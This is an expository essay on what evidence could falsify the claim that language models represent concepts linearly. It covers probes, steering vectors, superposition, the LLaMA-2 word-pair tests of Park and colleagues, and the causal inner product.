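# What evidence would falsify the claim that language models represent concepts linearly

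## What it means to say a concept is represented linearly

The linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims about how neural networks, especially language models, encode concepts. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The hypothesis is that a concept such as "this text is in French" corresponds to a direction in that space, or to a flat subspace of a few dimensions, and that moving a point along the direction adds or removes the concept. The idea goes back at least to 2013, when researchers found that in the word vectors of recurrent language models, the step from "king" to "queen" roughly matched the step from "man" to "woman". The name spread much later. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers using the term in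 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. A large share of these papers use the hypothesis to justify linear tools without testing it. Whether any observation could falsify the hypothesis depends on which claim an author means.

### Inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. It looks up a vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position.

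Nearly all current language models are transformers, and each transformer layer has two blocks. An attention block brings in information from earlier positions. A feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither block overwrites the activation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update, leaving out some rescaling steps, as a sum:

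new activation = old activation + attention output + feed-forward output

Every block adds its output to a running total, a vector called the residual stream. It is therefore natural to ask whether the final vector also breaks down into a sum of meaningful parts.

After the last layer, the model scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of that token's vector and the final activation (multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products). Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The scoring step is linear in the final activation, and most of the theory about linear representations concerns this step. A proof about the last layer does not cover activations from the middle of the network, because they still pass through several nonlinear blocks before scoring.

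### Reading activations and changing them

To find out whether an activation contains information about a concept, researchers train a probe. They freeze the model, collect its activations on labeled texts, and fit a small separate predictor that takes an activation and outputs a label. A linear probe computes w · h + b, where h is the activation, w is a vector of weights, and b is a single number. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe predicts yes when the result is positive. A nonlinear probe replaces the weighted sum with a more flexible function, usually a small neural network.

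A successful probe shows that the information is present in an accessible form, but not that the network treats the concept as a unit. For example, a network might have one neuron for red squares, one for red circles and one for red triangles. A linear probe can add the three activations and predict "red" perfectly, although nothing in the network represents red itself. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal of interpretability research, makes this point with a toy example of coloured shapes.

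Interventions test how the network uses its activations. A researcher can add a steering vector to the activations to change a chosen aspect of the model's behaviour. A common method is to average the activations over French texts, subtract the average over English texts, and add a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model processes a new text. If the model then continues in French, the direction has a causal effect.

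An interchange intervention uses two inputs. Take "The keys on the table" as the base and "The key on the table" as the source. The researcher replaces one part of the base activation with the matching part of the source activation and lets the model carry on. If the next verb changes from "are" to "is" and nothing else changes, that part controls grammatical number. The part need not be a set of neurons. In one widely used form the researcher computes

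h(new) = Rᵀ[(I − Π) R h(base) + Π R h(source)]

R rotates the space so that the part of interest lines up with a few coordinates. Π keeps those coordinates, I − Π keeps the others, and Rᵀ rotates the result back. The researcher chooses the number of swapped coordinates before learning the rotation from data.

### Features as directions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the formulation that made the hypothesis popular. They call a representation linear if each feature has its own direction. Write W₁, W₂ and so on for the directions, and x₁, x₂ and so on for how strongly each feature is active. The activation is then

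h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

A model's representation of a French text about dogs includes some amount of the French vector plus some amount of the dog vector. Only this combination of vectors has to be linear, and the model can use any computation, however complicated, to work out from the raw words that the text is in French.

Elhage and colleagues expect networks to represent features linearly because networks consist mostly of linear maps. A neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly represented feature in a single step, whereas decoding a nonlinear code takes extra layers. Nonlinear codes are therefore inefficient but possible, and they construct one themselves.

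A model can represent more features than it has dimensions. A space of thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are nearly at right angles, and storing features along them is called superposition. Because the angles are not exactly right angles, one active feature looks like slight activity in many others. This interference stays small if only a few features are active at a time. In the simplest demonstration, Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. The network stored only the two most important features when the features were often active together, but began to store more when they were rarely active.

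A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding such directions without labels. It is a separate network trained to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary, which is the 2022 formula with both the directions and the strengths unknown. The method assumes this sum from the start, and training will produce a dictionary whatever the activations look like, so the dictionary alone doesn't prove that the language model computes with those vectors. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore calls for causal tests in addition to good reconstruction.

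The 2022 paper acknowledges that, under its definition, whether a representation is linear "depends on what you consider to be the features", and that even a nonlinear code can be redescribed as a linear one with more exotic features. In the extreme case, a researcher could treat each text as its own feature, with that text's activation as its direction. The formula would then hold exactly but be worthless. So a claim of linearity can fail only if researchers fix the features before looking at the activations.

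The formula also does not guarantee that a linear probe can recover the features. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish linear representation, where the activation is a weighted sum of feature vectors, from linear accessibility, where a linear probe recovers each feature's strength to within a small error. Suppose "cat" has the vector (1, 0) and "happy" has the vector (1, 1). Probing for cat along its own vector fails because a happy text without a cat also scores 1. The probe (1, −1) works because it gives 1 for cat and 0 for happy. The best probe for a feature may therefore point in a different direction from the feature's own vector.

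When many features share few dimensions, some error is unavoidable, and it grows with k, the number of features active at once. By a classical result, a nonlinear decoder can recover all m features from a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k). Garg and colleagues prove that linear probes need at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions, and that on the order of k² log m is enough. Doubling k roughly doubles the number of dimensions that suffices for the nonlinear decoder but roughly quadruples the number that linear probes need. A linear probe can therefore fail on a representation that is linear in the 2022 sense.

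*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from geometry. A steering vector is a displacement between activations, while a probe is a function that assigns a number to each activation. If the coordinates of the space change without changing what the network computes, the two transform by different rules, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers of the same length. Evidence about one therefore does not automatically apply to the other.

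### All features or some

In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the claim, based on how many features it covers. In the weak version, some or many of the features a network uses are represented as directions, while in the strong version all or the vast majority are.

One counterexample, a feature that a network uses but does not represent as a direction, is enough to refute the claim that all features are represented linearly. The weaker claim that some features are represented linearly already has plenty of supporting examples, and a new counterexample doesn't undermine them. Lee and colleagues imagine a defender replying, "well, that wasn't one of the *some* features!" To refute the weaker claim, a critic would have to overturn all the positive findings and show that no feature has a direction.

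A single exception would falsify the strong version only if it covers all features. Smith softens it to the "vast majority", so a critic would have to show that exceptions are common. This is much harder to test because there is no agreed list of a model's features from which to calculate a proportion.

Positive results provide little evidence for the strong version. Smith considers the weak version well supported and the strong one much more speculative, and warns against treating the examples that fit as typical. Researchers mostly search with linear tools, so even if they find a thousand directions with a probe or a sparse autoencoder, they learn little about anything the network stores in another form.

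Even a claim about all features covers only the features a network *uses*, so failing to find a direction for a human concept is no counterexample if the network doesn't use that concept. Conversely, a network might use a direction with no simple human meaning. Smith's example is an internal counter, like a loop variable in a program, which makes sense only to someone who knows the program. Smith also raises the possibility, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that some knowledge has no explicit representation. A chess-playing network could move its knights correctly by combining many heuristics, with no vector for the rule. This would count against the strong version if "feature" includes such implicit knowledge, but not if it includes only the intermediate quantities that the network computes.

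### Addition and scaling

Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, returned to the definition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes from the AI company's interpretability team. He wrote that the original wording had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He was responding to work on features that seem to need more than one dimension, such as days of the week arranged in a circle.

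Olah proposed reserving the term "linear representation" for the mathematical property, which has two parts. Composition as addition means that the network represents two features together by adding their vectors. Intensity as scaling means that a stronger presence of a feature gives a longer vector in the same direction. Under this definition, a feature can be a whole curve or surface of possible values rather than a single line, provided that each point on it can shrink towards zero (or a common starting point) along a straight ray without changing its meaning. For example, Tuesday and Wednesday can lie at different angles on a circle, with the length of each vector representing how strongly that day is present.

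Olah thinks it matters most that features add and scale. If some features have several dimensions, most existing methods need little change, since researchers can still probe for Tuesday as a direction and add a vector to add a meaning. If addition and scaling fail, he writes, it is "back to the drawing board". Researchers interpret a network's weights by asking how they act on each feature separately. This works only if the activation is a sum of features, because a linear map applied to a sum gives the sum of its effects on the parts.

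A feature represented as a circle refutes the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, but it does not refute Olah's revised version. A vector whose meaning changes as it gets longer would count against that version, as would a pair of features whose joint representation is not the sum of their separate representations.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, suggest a possible example of the first problem. Some features in their small trained networks seem to encode a value, such as the cosine of an angle or a coordinate on a map, rather than whether something is present. Doubling a vector that encodes a cosine of 0.4 gives a cosine of 0.8, which represents a different angle, not a more intense version of the same one. Doubling it again gives 1.6, which is not a possible cosine. One could reply that the feature is the number itself, which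 should double when its vector does. But this reply preserves linearity by changing what counts as the feature, and the freedom to do that is what made the 2022 definition hard to refute.

Olah also considered a third condition, that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity up to some noise, but was not sure it belonged in the definition. The results of Garg and colleagues are a reason to state this condition separately, since representing features by addition does not guarantee that a linear function can recover their intensities.

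### A claim that can fail

Lee and colleagues argue for narrower claims because they think the question "Is the linear representation hypothesis true?" has no answer as it stands. A testable claim concerns one feature and specifies the model, the layer or other location in it, the exact definition of the feature, the data, and how much error to tolerate. It must also specify whether it is about how the model forms the feature or how the model uses it.

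Formation means that one can read the feature off the activation linearly. The condition is that some matrix W and vector b exist for which

E[ loss( W h(x) + b, y(x) ) ] ≤ ε, with x drawn from D

Here x is an input, D is the distribution of inputs under study, and h(x) is the activation at the chosen layer. y(x) is the correct value of the feature, for instance 1 for French and 0 for other languages, and W h(x) + b is the linear guess at that value. The loss measures how wrong the guess is, E averages the loss over the inputs, and ε is the largest average loss allowed. If the loss is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one, the average loss is the error rate, and ε = 0.05 means accuracy must be at least 95 per cent.

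Each of these choices can change whether a concept counts as linearly represented. If only 3 per cent of the texts in D are French, a probe that always answers "not French" passes at ε = 0.05 without using the activation. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, a linear probe can usually fit any labels on 1,000 examples, so the test has to use texts the probe was not trained on. The loss determines how strict the linearity requirement is. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) distinguishes features that a flat boundary merely separates from features whose value an affine function (a weighted sum plus a constant) recovers with small error on every input. A network can easily combine features of the second kind, for example by computing "French and about dogs" with two neurons in the next step, but separability alone does not guarantee this.

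Use means that the representation affects the model's output. The researcher specifies an intervention, such as adding a steering vector or swapping part of the activation, and the claim holds if the output changes as it would if the feature were different. A probe alone cannot establish this, because a network may carry information that its later layers don't use. Lee and colleagues make formation a precondition of use, so in their scheme a working steering vector is not enough to show that a concept is represented linearly.

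Lee and colleagues' formation condition doesn't require Olah's two rules, that features add and that vectors keep their meaning as they grow. A network could break both rules and still meet the condition for every feature on a list, if a linear probe happened to work on the data in question. Lee and colleagues describe the better test, but passing it supports a weaker claim than Olah's definition.

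### Blaming something else

The prediction follows from linearity together with a set of auxiliary assumptions, so a failed test shows only that at least one of these, linearity included, is false. Four of the auxiliary assumptions come up repeatedly.

A test can fail to find a linear representation even when the model has one. The labels may suit a person but not the network. Lee and colleagues cite a network trained on the board game Othello, where labelling the discs differently turned a mediocre linear probe into a nearly perfect one. The test may also use the wrong layer. In one study they review, probes and steering for traits such as truthfulness and sycophancy worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model, so testing only the last layer would have underestimated how well they work. The estimate of the direction may be poor. If the French examples are mostly about Paris, the difference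 in averages mixes language with geography, and a failure to steer may be due more to how the direction was estimated than to the model. Results can also depend on the test data. GloVe word vectors scored 75 per cent on one collection of analogies of the king-and-queen type and under 30 per cent on a larger one.

Any of these explanations could be true, but they can also be used to excuse a failed prediction. An explanation deserves to be taken seriously when it leads to a new prediction that someone then tests. For example, if the labels were the problem, a probe trained on better labels should work on games it has never seen. Training a nonlinear probe on the same activations and labels also helps identify the cause. If it succeeds where the linear probe fails, the information was present and the labels made sense, so the assumption of linearity is the most likely problem. However, a flexible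 enough probe may have learned the task from the labels, even if the network hadn't computed the answer.

Naming the model, layer, feature, data and tolerance in advance rules out most of these ways to avoid refutation, because moving to another layer after a failure then amounts to making a new claim. But each refutation applies only to the case named. A failure for one concept at layer 12 of one model doesn't refute the claim for layer 13, and it counts against the strong version only if the network really uses that concept at layer 12 in some other form.

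## Word pairs in LLaMA-2: the subspace, unembedding and embedding versions

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) turned the hypothesis into definitions, proved theorems from them, and ran tests on LLaMA-2 7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model from Meta. In a short talk about the work, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Veitch (2023) described wanting to know whether the hypothesis was true, then quickly switching to the question of what it means.

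Researchers had used "linear representation" to mean at least three things. In the subspace notion, the steps from "king" to "queen", from "man" to "woman" and between all similar pairs lie along one line. In the measurement notion, a linear probe can detect the concept, for example whether the next word will be French or English. In the intervention notion, adding a steering vector changes the concept without changing others. Evidence for one of these doesn't obviously bear on the others. Park and colleagues start from the subspace notion and show that, at the last step of a language model, it leads to versions of the other two.

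### Concepts as lists of word pairs

Park and colleagues define a concept as anything about the output that can change on its own. For example, a text can change from English to French without changing its meaning, or from describing a man to describing a woman while staying in English. They consider only concepts with two values and assume that the value can be identified from the word itself, as male can from "king". A list of counterfactual pairs such as (king, queen) and (man, woman) therefore fixes the concept before anyone looks at the model's vectors. This removes much of the freedom to redefine features that made the 2022 definition hard to refute.

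However, the researcher chooses the concept, and Veitch points out that it need not correspond to anything inside the model. A concept that fails the test is therefore not by itself a counterexample to the strong version.

Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Gender and English-to-French are separable because all four combinations exist: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word cannot switch to both languages at once.

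The model enters only through its final scoring step. Write λ(x) for the final activation after a context x, and γ(y) for the vector of a vocabulary word y. Then

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x) · γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x) · γ(y′))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The λ vectors make up the embedding space and the γ vectors the unembedding space. The two spaces have the same number of dimensions, and each has its own version of the subspace notion.

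### Parallel word differences give a probe

A concept W has an unembedding representation, a direction γ_W, if

γ(y₁) − γ(y₀) = α γ_W, with α > 0

for every counterfactual pair (y₀, y₁). The number α can vary from pair to pair, so the differences may have different lengths, but they must all point the same way. One pair whose difference points elsewhere breaks the definition.

To see how this yields a probe, take a context that has to end in "king" or "queen", and consider the log-odds of "queen", which is the logarithm of its probability divided by that of "king". Both probabilities have the same denominator, so it cancels:

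log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x) · γ(queen) − λ(x) · γ(king)

= λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

= α λ(x) · γ_W

The first two lines hold for any softmax model. For any two words, the difference between their vectors is a perfect linear probe for which word is more likely to come next. Only the last line uses the hypothesis, by replacing this pair's difference with a direction common to all the pairs. Under the unembedding version, the probe direction therefore can't change from pair to pair. Suppose the gender direction were (1, 0) for king and queen but (1, 1) for man and woman. The context vector (1, −2) would then favour "queen" over "king" but "man" over "woman", and no single direction could serve as the gender probe for both pairs.

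Park and colleagues suggest thinking of γ_W as an ideal probe. If French texts were mostly about men, an ordinary probe for gender could learn to use the language of the text as a clue. Word pairs that differ only in gender don't contain that correlation.

*All or None* (2024) proves that two word differences are parallel if and only if the log-probability ratios of the two pairs are proportional. The equivalence holds only within a subspace, because a component orthogonal to every context vector doesn't affect any probability. One could therefore test the unembedding version from a model's outputs alone, by checking whether the log-odds of "queen" over "king" stay proportional to those of "woman" over "man" as the context changes.

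### Steering one concept at a time

The embedding version concerns contexts instead of words. Compare "He is the monarch of England," with "She is the monarch of England,". Ideally the second makes female words likelier and changes nothing else. A concept W has an embedding representation λ_W if

λ(x₁) − λ(x₀) = β λ_W, with β > 0

for every two contexts x₀ and x₁ that meet these conditions:

P(W = 1 | x₁) > P(W = 1 | x₀)

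P(Z = 1 | W, x₁) = P(Z = 1 | W, x₀) for every Z causally separable from W

x₁ makes the target value more likely. Among words of a given gender, it does not change the relative probability of English and French words, or of capitalized and lowercase words.

Put both conditions through the log-odds formula. The inequality becomes λ_W · γ_W > 0, and the equality becomes λ_W · γ_Z = 0. Now add c times λ_W to any context vector λ:

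log-odds of W: α(λ + cλ_W) · γ_W = αλ · γ_W + αc(λ_W · γ_W), which rises with c

log-odds of Z: α(λ + cλ_W) · γ_Z = αλ · γ_Z, which does not change

The definition therefore rules out off-target effects from steering. Steering the model from "king" towards "queen", however strongly, must not change the odds of "King" against "king".

This version is harder to refute than the one about words, because nobody can list the qualifying contexts in advance. If the step between two prompts points the wrong way, a defender can reply that the prompts also differed in tone or topic and so did not qualify. Park and colleagues describe suitable prompts as difficult to find. They prove that the word vectors alone determine λ_W if the unembedding representations of W and enough separable concepts form a basis of the whole space. LLaMA-2 7B has 4,096 dimensions, so this would take 4,095 concepts besides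 W.

### Four words in two dimensions

A small example shows why reading and steering need different directions. In it, four words have the unembedding vectors king (0, 0), queen (1, 0), roi (1, 2) and reine (2, 2). Queen minus king and reine minus roi are both (1, 0), so this is the unembedding direction for gender. Roi minus king and reine minus queen are both (1, 2), which is the direction for English-to-French. Both concepts satisfy the unembedding version exactly.

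Suppose the context vector is (0, 0), which makes all four words equally likely. The obvious way to steer towards female is to add the gender direction (1, 0). But (1, 0) · (1, 2) = 1, so the log-odds of French rise by as much as the log-odds of female. To shift gender alone, one needs a vector whose dot product with (1, 2) is zero and whose dot product with (1, 0) is positive. In two dimensions only the positive multiples of (2, −1) qualify. Half of (2, −1) moves gender exactly as far as (1, 0) does:

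| Added to the context vector | king | queen | roi | reine | female in total | French in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| (1, 0) | 7% | 20% | 20% | 53% | 73% | 73% |
| (1, −0.5) | 13% | 37% | 13% | 37% | 73% | 50% |

The direction used to read gender and the direction used to change it are 27 degrees apart. A researcher who steered with (1, 0) and saw the text shift toward French might conclude that gender has no linear representation in this model, even though it has a perfect one. An off-target shift counts against the hypothesis only if the researcher steered with the right kind of vector. Yao and colleagues prove more generally that no coordinate-independent rule converts probes into steering vectors unless one first chooses a way to measure lengths and angles.

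Park and colleagues choose an inner product under which separable concepts are orthogonal. In practice, they multiply γ_W by the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. For the four words above, this turns (1, 0) into (4, −2), which is the correct steering direction.

### Twenty-seven concepts

For the test on LLaMA-2, Park and colleagues collected 641 word pairs for 27 concepts. Most come from a standard collection of analogies, such as verb endings, plurals, comparatives, and countries with their capitals. Four concepts are translations between languages, and another pairs common words with rarer synonyms. The number of pairs per concept ranges from four (pronouns and their possessives) to 63 (singular and plural nouns).

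The procedure leaves out one pair at a time. To test (king, queen), it averages the differences of all the other gender pairs, scales the average to unit length, and projects the difference between "king" and "queen" onto it. As a baseline, it projects the differences within 100,000 random word pairs onto the same direction. If the gender pairs share a direction, the left-out pair should line up with it better than random pairs do.

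The pairs lined up substantially better than random pairs for 26 of the 27 concepts. The exception was thing-to-part, with pairs such as (bus, seats). Park and colleagues call it the sole exception in their main text, but in their appendix they write more loosely of "some concepts, such as" thing-to-part.

The score of 26 out of 27 overstates the number of separate successes, because six of the concepts pair the same four verb forms ("add", "adds", "adding", "added") in different ways. Five of the lists also have fewer than ten word pairs. But some noise biases the test against the hypothesis. LLaMA-2 splits words such as "princess" into several tokens, so they have no vector of their own, and the token for the French word "est" also begins English words such as "estuary".

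A bigger problem is that random pairs are an easy baseline to beat. If every country were matched with the wrong capital, the average difference would stay exactly the same, because it equals the average capital vector minus the average country vector. The average projection onto that direction would also stay the same, apart from a small effect of leaving one pair out. High projections therefore show that country words and capital words are separated in the space, but not that each capital has the same offset from its own country. Comparing the real pairs with shuffled ones would distinguish these possibilities. The concern is most obvious for thing-to-colour, which passed even though its pairs include (ant, black), two words that don't really differ in just one respect.

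In *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, Proietti and Lenci (2025) looked more closely at the failure of thing-to-part, using much larger lists, one with 576 wholes and 1,026 parts. They recovered the relation only partially. They found that parts belonging to one class of things occupied coherent subspaces, but found no sign of a general part-whole direction.

Thing-to-part may have failed because the concept was badly chosen. Linguists whom Proietti and Lenci cite divide "part of" into at least six relations, including those between handle and cup, tree and forest, and gin and martini. A narrower relation, such as that between an animal and its limbs, may have its own direction, which new word pairs could test. Either way, the unembedding version is false for the thing-to-part pairs that Park and colleagues listed.

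### Almost surely parallel, or just better than random

The definition requires the differences to be parallel "almost surely", meaning with probability one for a randomly drawn pair. For a finite list in which every pair has some chance of being drawn, every difference must be exactly parallel. Read literally, this is almost certainly false of any trained model. By the log-odds formula, exactly parallel differences would mean that every context favouring "queen" over "king" also favours "woman" over "man". A sentence about the strongest piece in chess should favour "queen" over "king", but there is no reason for it to favour "woman" over "man".

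Park and colleagues accept that the definition will hold only approximately in practice, so they test whether pairs align better than chance. This test is much weaker than the definition. If random differences were spread evenly over all directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, their cosines with the concept direction would have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. A word pair with a cosine of 0.1 would be more than six standard deviations above that mean, even though its difference would lie 84 degrees from the concept direction.

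So any real model we measure will violate the strict claim, while the loose claim can hold even when the differences are nearly perpendicular to their supposed direction. A useful test would set a tolerance between these extremes. Because the theorem relates directions to log-odds, the tolerance could be a limit on prediction error, chosen in advance. Researchers could estimate γ_W from some pairs, then use it to predict the log-odds of a new pair over many contexts, fitting only that pair's α.

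### From words to contexts

Two further experiments take directions estimated from words alone and apply them to contexts. For the probe test, Park and colleagues took passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia that led up to words such as "musique" or "música", 218 in French and 214 in Spanish. As predicted, the French-to-Spanish direction gave negative scores for French passages and positive scores for Spanish ones. The gender direction did not separate the languages.

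Unlike an ordinary probe, this one was built without labelled passages, and the theory fixed its threshold at zero. But part of its success is guaranteed. Any model that predicts "música" after a Spanish passage must give a positive score along the difference between "música" and "musique", because that score is the log-odds. Beyond this, the experiment shows that one averaged direction works across many word pairs.

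The steering test used the words "king", "queen", "King" and "Queen", which vary gender and capitalisation separately. It used 15 contexts that ChatGPT-4 wrote to call for "king" and for which LLaMA-2 ranked that word first. Adding the gender vector raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" without changing those of "King" over "king". Adding the capitalisation vector raised the log-odds of "King" over "king" without changing those of "queen" over "king", and adding a French-to-Spanish vector changed neither, all as the theorem predicts.

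They also looked at the model's top choices for the next word. After "Long live the", the most likely word was "king" without steering, "Queen" at strength 0.1 and "queen" at 0.2. By 0.3, "king" had left the top five, which were now "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women". But after "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", "queen" never ranked first, while "her" did at strength 0.2 and "woman" did at 0.3 and 0.4. The token "her" ranked fourth without steering, probably because it also begins "hereditary".

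This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only the odds within named pairs. A steering vector can leave all of those odds unchanged and still move probability to words outside the pairs. Park, Nief and colleagues make this criticism of the earlier work in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026), noting that "logit differences are not probabilities". They steered another model, Gemma-3-4B, from plain verbs towards third-person forms after text ending "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Adding the probe vector directly eventually produced verbs such as "maintains", but along the way much of the probability moved to the unrelated word "to".

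Some of the leakage comes from adding a reading direction where a steering direction is needed, as in the four-word example. Steering along the average difference between context vectors, the kind of vector the embedding version calls for, often kept the total probability of the paired words steady, but the ranking of unrelated words could still change. An experimenter therefore has to define "leaves other concepts alone", because the same vector can pass a test on paired words and fail one on the whole vocabulary.

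### Proofs about the last layer, evidence from the middle

All these proofs concern the final scoring step, and Park and colleagues say plainly that they do not address intermediate layers.

The main theory of why the differences should be parallel has the same limit, because its results concern only the vectors that enter the softmax. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) studies a simplified world in which each word corresponds to a unique combination of yes-or-no concepts. Suppose that in any context that doesn't settle the next word's gender, a model gives every pair the same log-odds of female over male. Then every pair's difference has the same dot product with that context's vector, so all the differences coincide within the space that such context vectors span. This happens, for instance, when the concepts are independent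 and the model has learned the right probabilities. The paper also proves that, even without this condition, gradient descent gradually aligns the differences in a simplified part of the training problem where the context vectors are held fixed.

Yet experimenters mostly find the clearest linear structure earlier in the network. In the studies that Lee and colleagues survey, probes and steering for sentiment work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end, and probes for the time and place of things level off about halfway through. The nonlinear representations in their survey appear most often in the last layer, where the theory favours linear ones. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports the same pattern for linear probes in six models processing right and wrong factual answers. Accuracy peaked between 21 and 52 per cent of the way through the network and then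 fell by 0.07 to 0.12.

The location of the peak depends on the method used to read the activations. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures linear readability with the logit lens, which applies the model's own final scoring step to earlier activations. This uses the unembedding directions of the 2023 theory in layers where no theorem supports them. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, accuracy was zero for all five families of concepts up to layer 15, and for four of the five it peaked at layers 23 and 24. A nonlinear method could detect one family, sequences, at layer 1, but the logit lens could not read it until layer 19. A probe trained separately at each layer can find whatever direction that layer uses, whereas the logit lens works only once the activations have taken on their final format. If the logit lens fails at layer 10, that is evidence against the *final*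 direction already applying there, but layer 10 may still have a direction of its own.

The usual explanation for the middle-layer advantage, from Skean and colleagues, is that semantic features emerge in the middle layers and the final layers become too specialised in next-word prediction, the pretraining task. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises this view and cites work on multilingual models in which activations for different languages grow more alike until about three-quarters of the way through and then diverge, as one would expect if the last layers convert a shared meaning into the words of one language. Lee and colleagues object that this explains why middle layers hold better information but not why that information should be more *linear*, which they list as an open problem.

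The comparison is also indirect, because the theory and the experiments concern different features. The 2023 concepts are contrasts between possible next words, which the last layer has to distinguish. Sentiment and truthfulness are properties of the text so far, and the final activation has to preserve them only to the extent that they affect the next word. Measuring how much of the gap is due to depth would require following one concept, with one set of labels, through every layer.

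### Extending the theory to middle layers

Lee and colleagues note that simple algebra can connect the three notions at any layer. If a feature is measured by the dot product v · h, adding a positive multiple of v to the activation h raises the measurement. But this is true of any vector v, including a random one, and it implies nothing about the model's output. Garg and colleagues do have results that apply to intermediate layers, but they assume linearity there instead of deriving it.

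A more substantial extension carries the softmax geometry backwards through the network. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, start from a matrix J that converts a small change δ in a middle activation into the resulting change Jδ in the final one. If a direction γ_W reads the concept at the end, its score changes by γ_W · Jδ, which equals (Jᵀγ_W) · δ. The vector q = Jᵀγ_W is therefore the reading direction at the middle layer. For steering, they want the step that changes the concept by a set amount while disturbing the model's predictions least. The disturbance, measured by the KL divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another), is approximately

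½ δᵀ G δ, with G = JᵀHJ

where H is the covariance of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. The best step is proportional to G⁻¹q, with a small correction because G is close to singular. As in the four-word example, a matrix has to convert the reading direction into a steering direction.

Wang and colleagues tested this on three kinds of verb ending in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. They compared methods at equal changes in the target concept, counting only cases where both methods achieved that change. In GPT-2 Small, the median disturbance to unrelated words was 1.4 to 6.5 times as large with five existing steering methods as with theirs. In the early and middle layers of the larger models, it was 1.8 to 3.6 times as large. Replacing only G with a flat geometry made the disturbance 1.3 times as large in GPT-2 Small and about 1.8 and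 2.5 times as large in the other two, so the geometry accounts for part of the gain. G's advantage over the flat geometry was no longer statistically significant in the deepest layers they tested in the two larger models, about three-quarters of the way through.

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) checked the formula for the disturbance in 11 models, at a quarter, half and three-quarters of their depth. Over 99 measurements with small steps, the ratio of actual to predicted change had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

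These results let us calculate the geometry of middle layers, but they don't extend the 2023 definitions to those layers. Any smooth function looks linear over a small enough step, so an accurate local formula is compatible with a highly nonlinear code. The matrix J and the reading direction q also depend on the text the model is processing. A middle layer has a single direction for a concept, as the unembedding version requires of word pairs, only if q points roughly the same way for every text. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, but it makes the claim easy to test by computing q for many texts and comparing the results. Unrelated directions would refute a shared middle-layer direction for that concept, even if the last layer had a perfect one. Existing results suggest some agreement, at least for verb endings. In GPT-2 Small, the best fixed steering vector disturbed unrelated words only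 1.4 times as much as a direction recomputed for each text.

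## The causal inner product and the test of orthogonality

In the steering experiments on LLaMA-2, multiplying a reading direction by the inverse covariance of the unembedding vectors turned it into a steering direction. Park and colleagues derive that step from the further claim that concepts which can vary independently lie at right angles. This claim needs care because training does not determine the angles between unembedding vectors.

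### Why training does not fix angles

Take any invertible matrix A and any constant vector β, and replace every word vector and every context vector as follows:

γ(y) → Aγ(y) + β

λ(x) → A⁻ᵀλ(x)

Here A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A, transposed. The score of a word becomes

(A⁻ᵀλ) · (Aγ + β) = λ · γ + λ · A⁻¹β

The last term is the same for every word, so softmax cancels it and the predictions don't change. The training loss depends on these vectors only through the predictions, so it is the same for every version.

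In the four-word example, the gender direction (1, 0) and the English-to-French direction (1, 2) are 63 degrees apart. Multiplying the second coordinate of every word vector by 10 and dividing that of every context vector by 10 changes the angle to 87 degrees. Using 0.1 instead of 10 changes it to 11 degrees. The same kind of change can be made by hand in LLaMA-2, because its last step before scoring multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. One can shrink that weight and enlarge the matching coordinate of every word vector. The ordinary cosine between two unembedding directions therefore depends on how the model is written down.

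### Right angles by definition

An inner product is a rule for measuring lengths and angles. Any inner product on this space has the form ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues, and M = I gives the ordinary dot product. Park and colleagues call an inner product causal if

⟨γ_W, γ_Z⟩ = 0 for every pair of causally separable concepts W and Z

Their unification theorem concerns a concept W that, together with d − 1 concepts separable from it, supplies a basis of the d-dimensional space. Under a causal inner product, Mγ_W is then the steering direction for W, up to a positive factor. The proof is short:

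(Mγ_W) · γ_W = ⟨γ_W, γ_W⟩ > 0

(Mγ_W) · γ_Z = ⟨γ_W, γ_Z⟩ = 0

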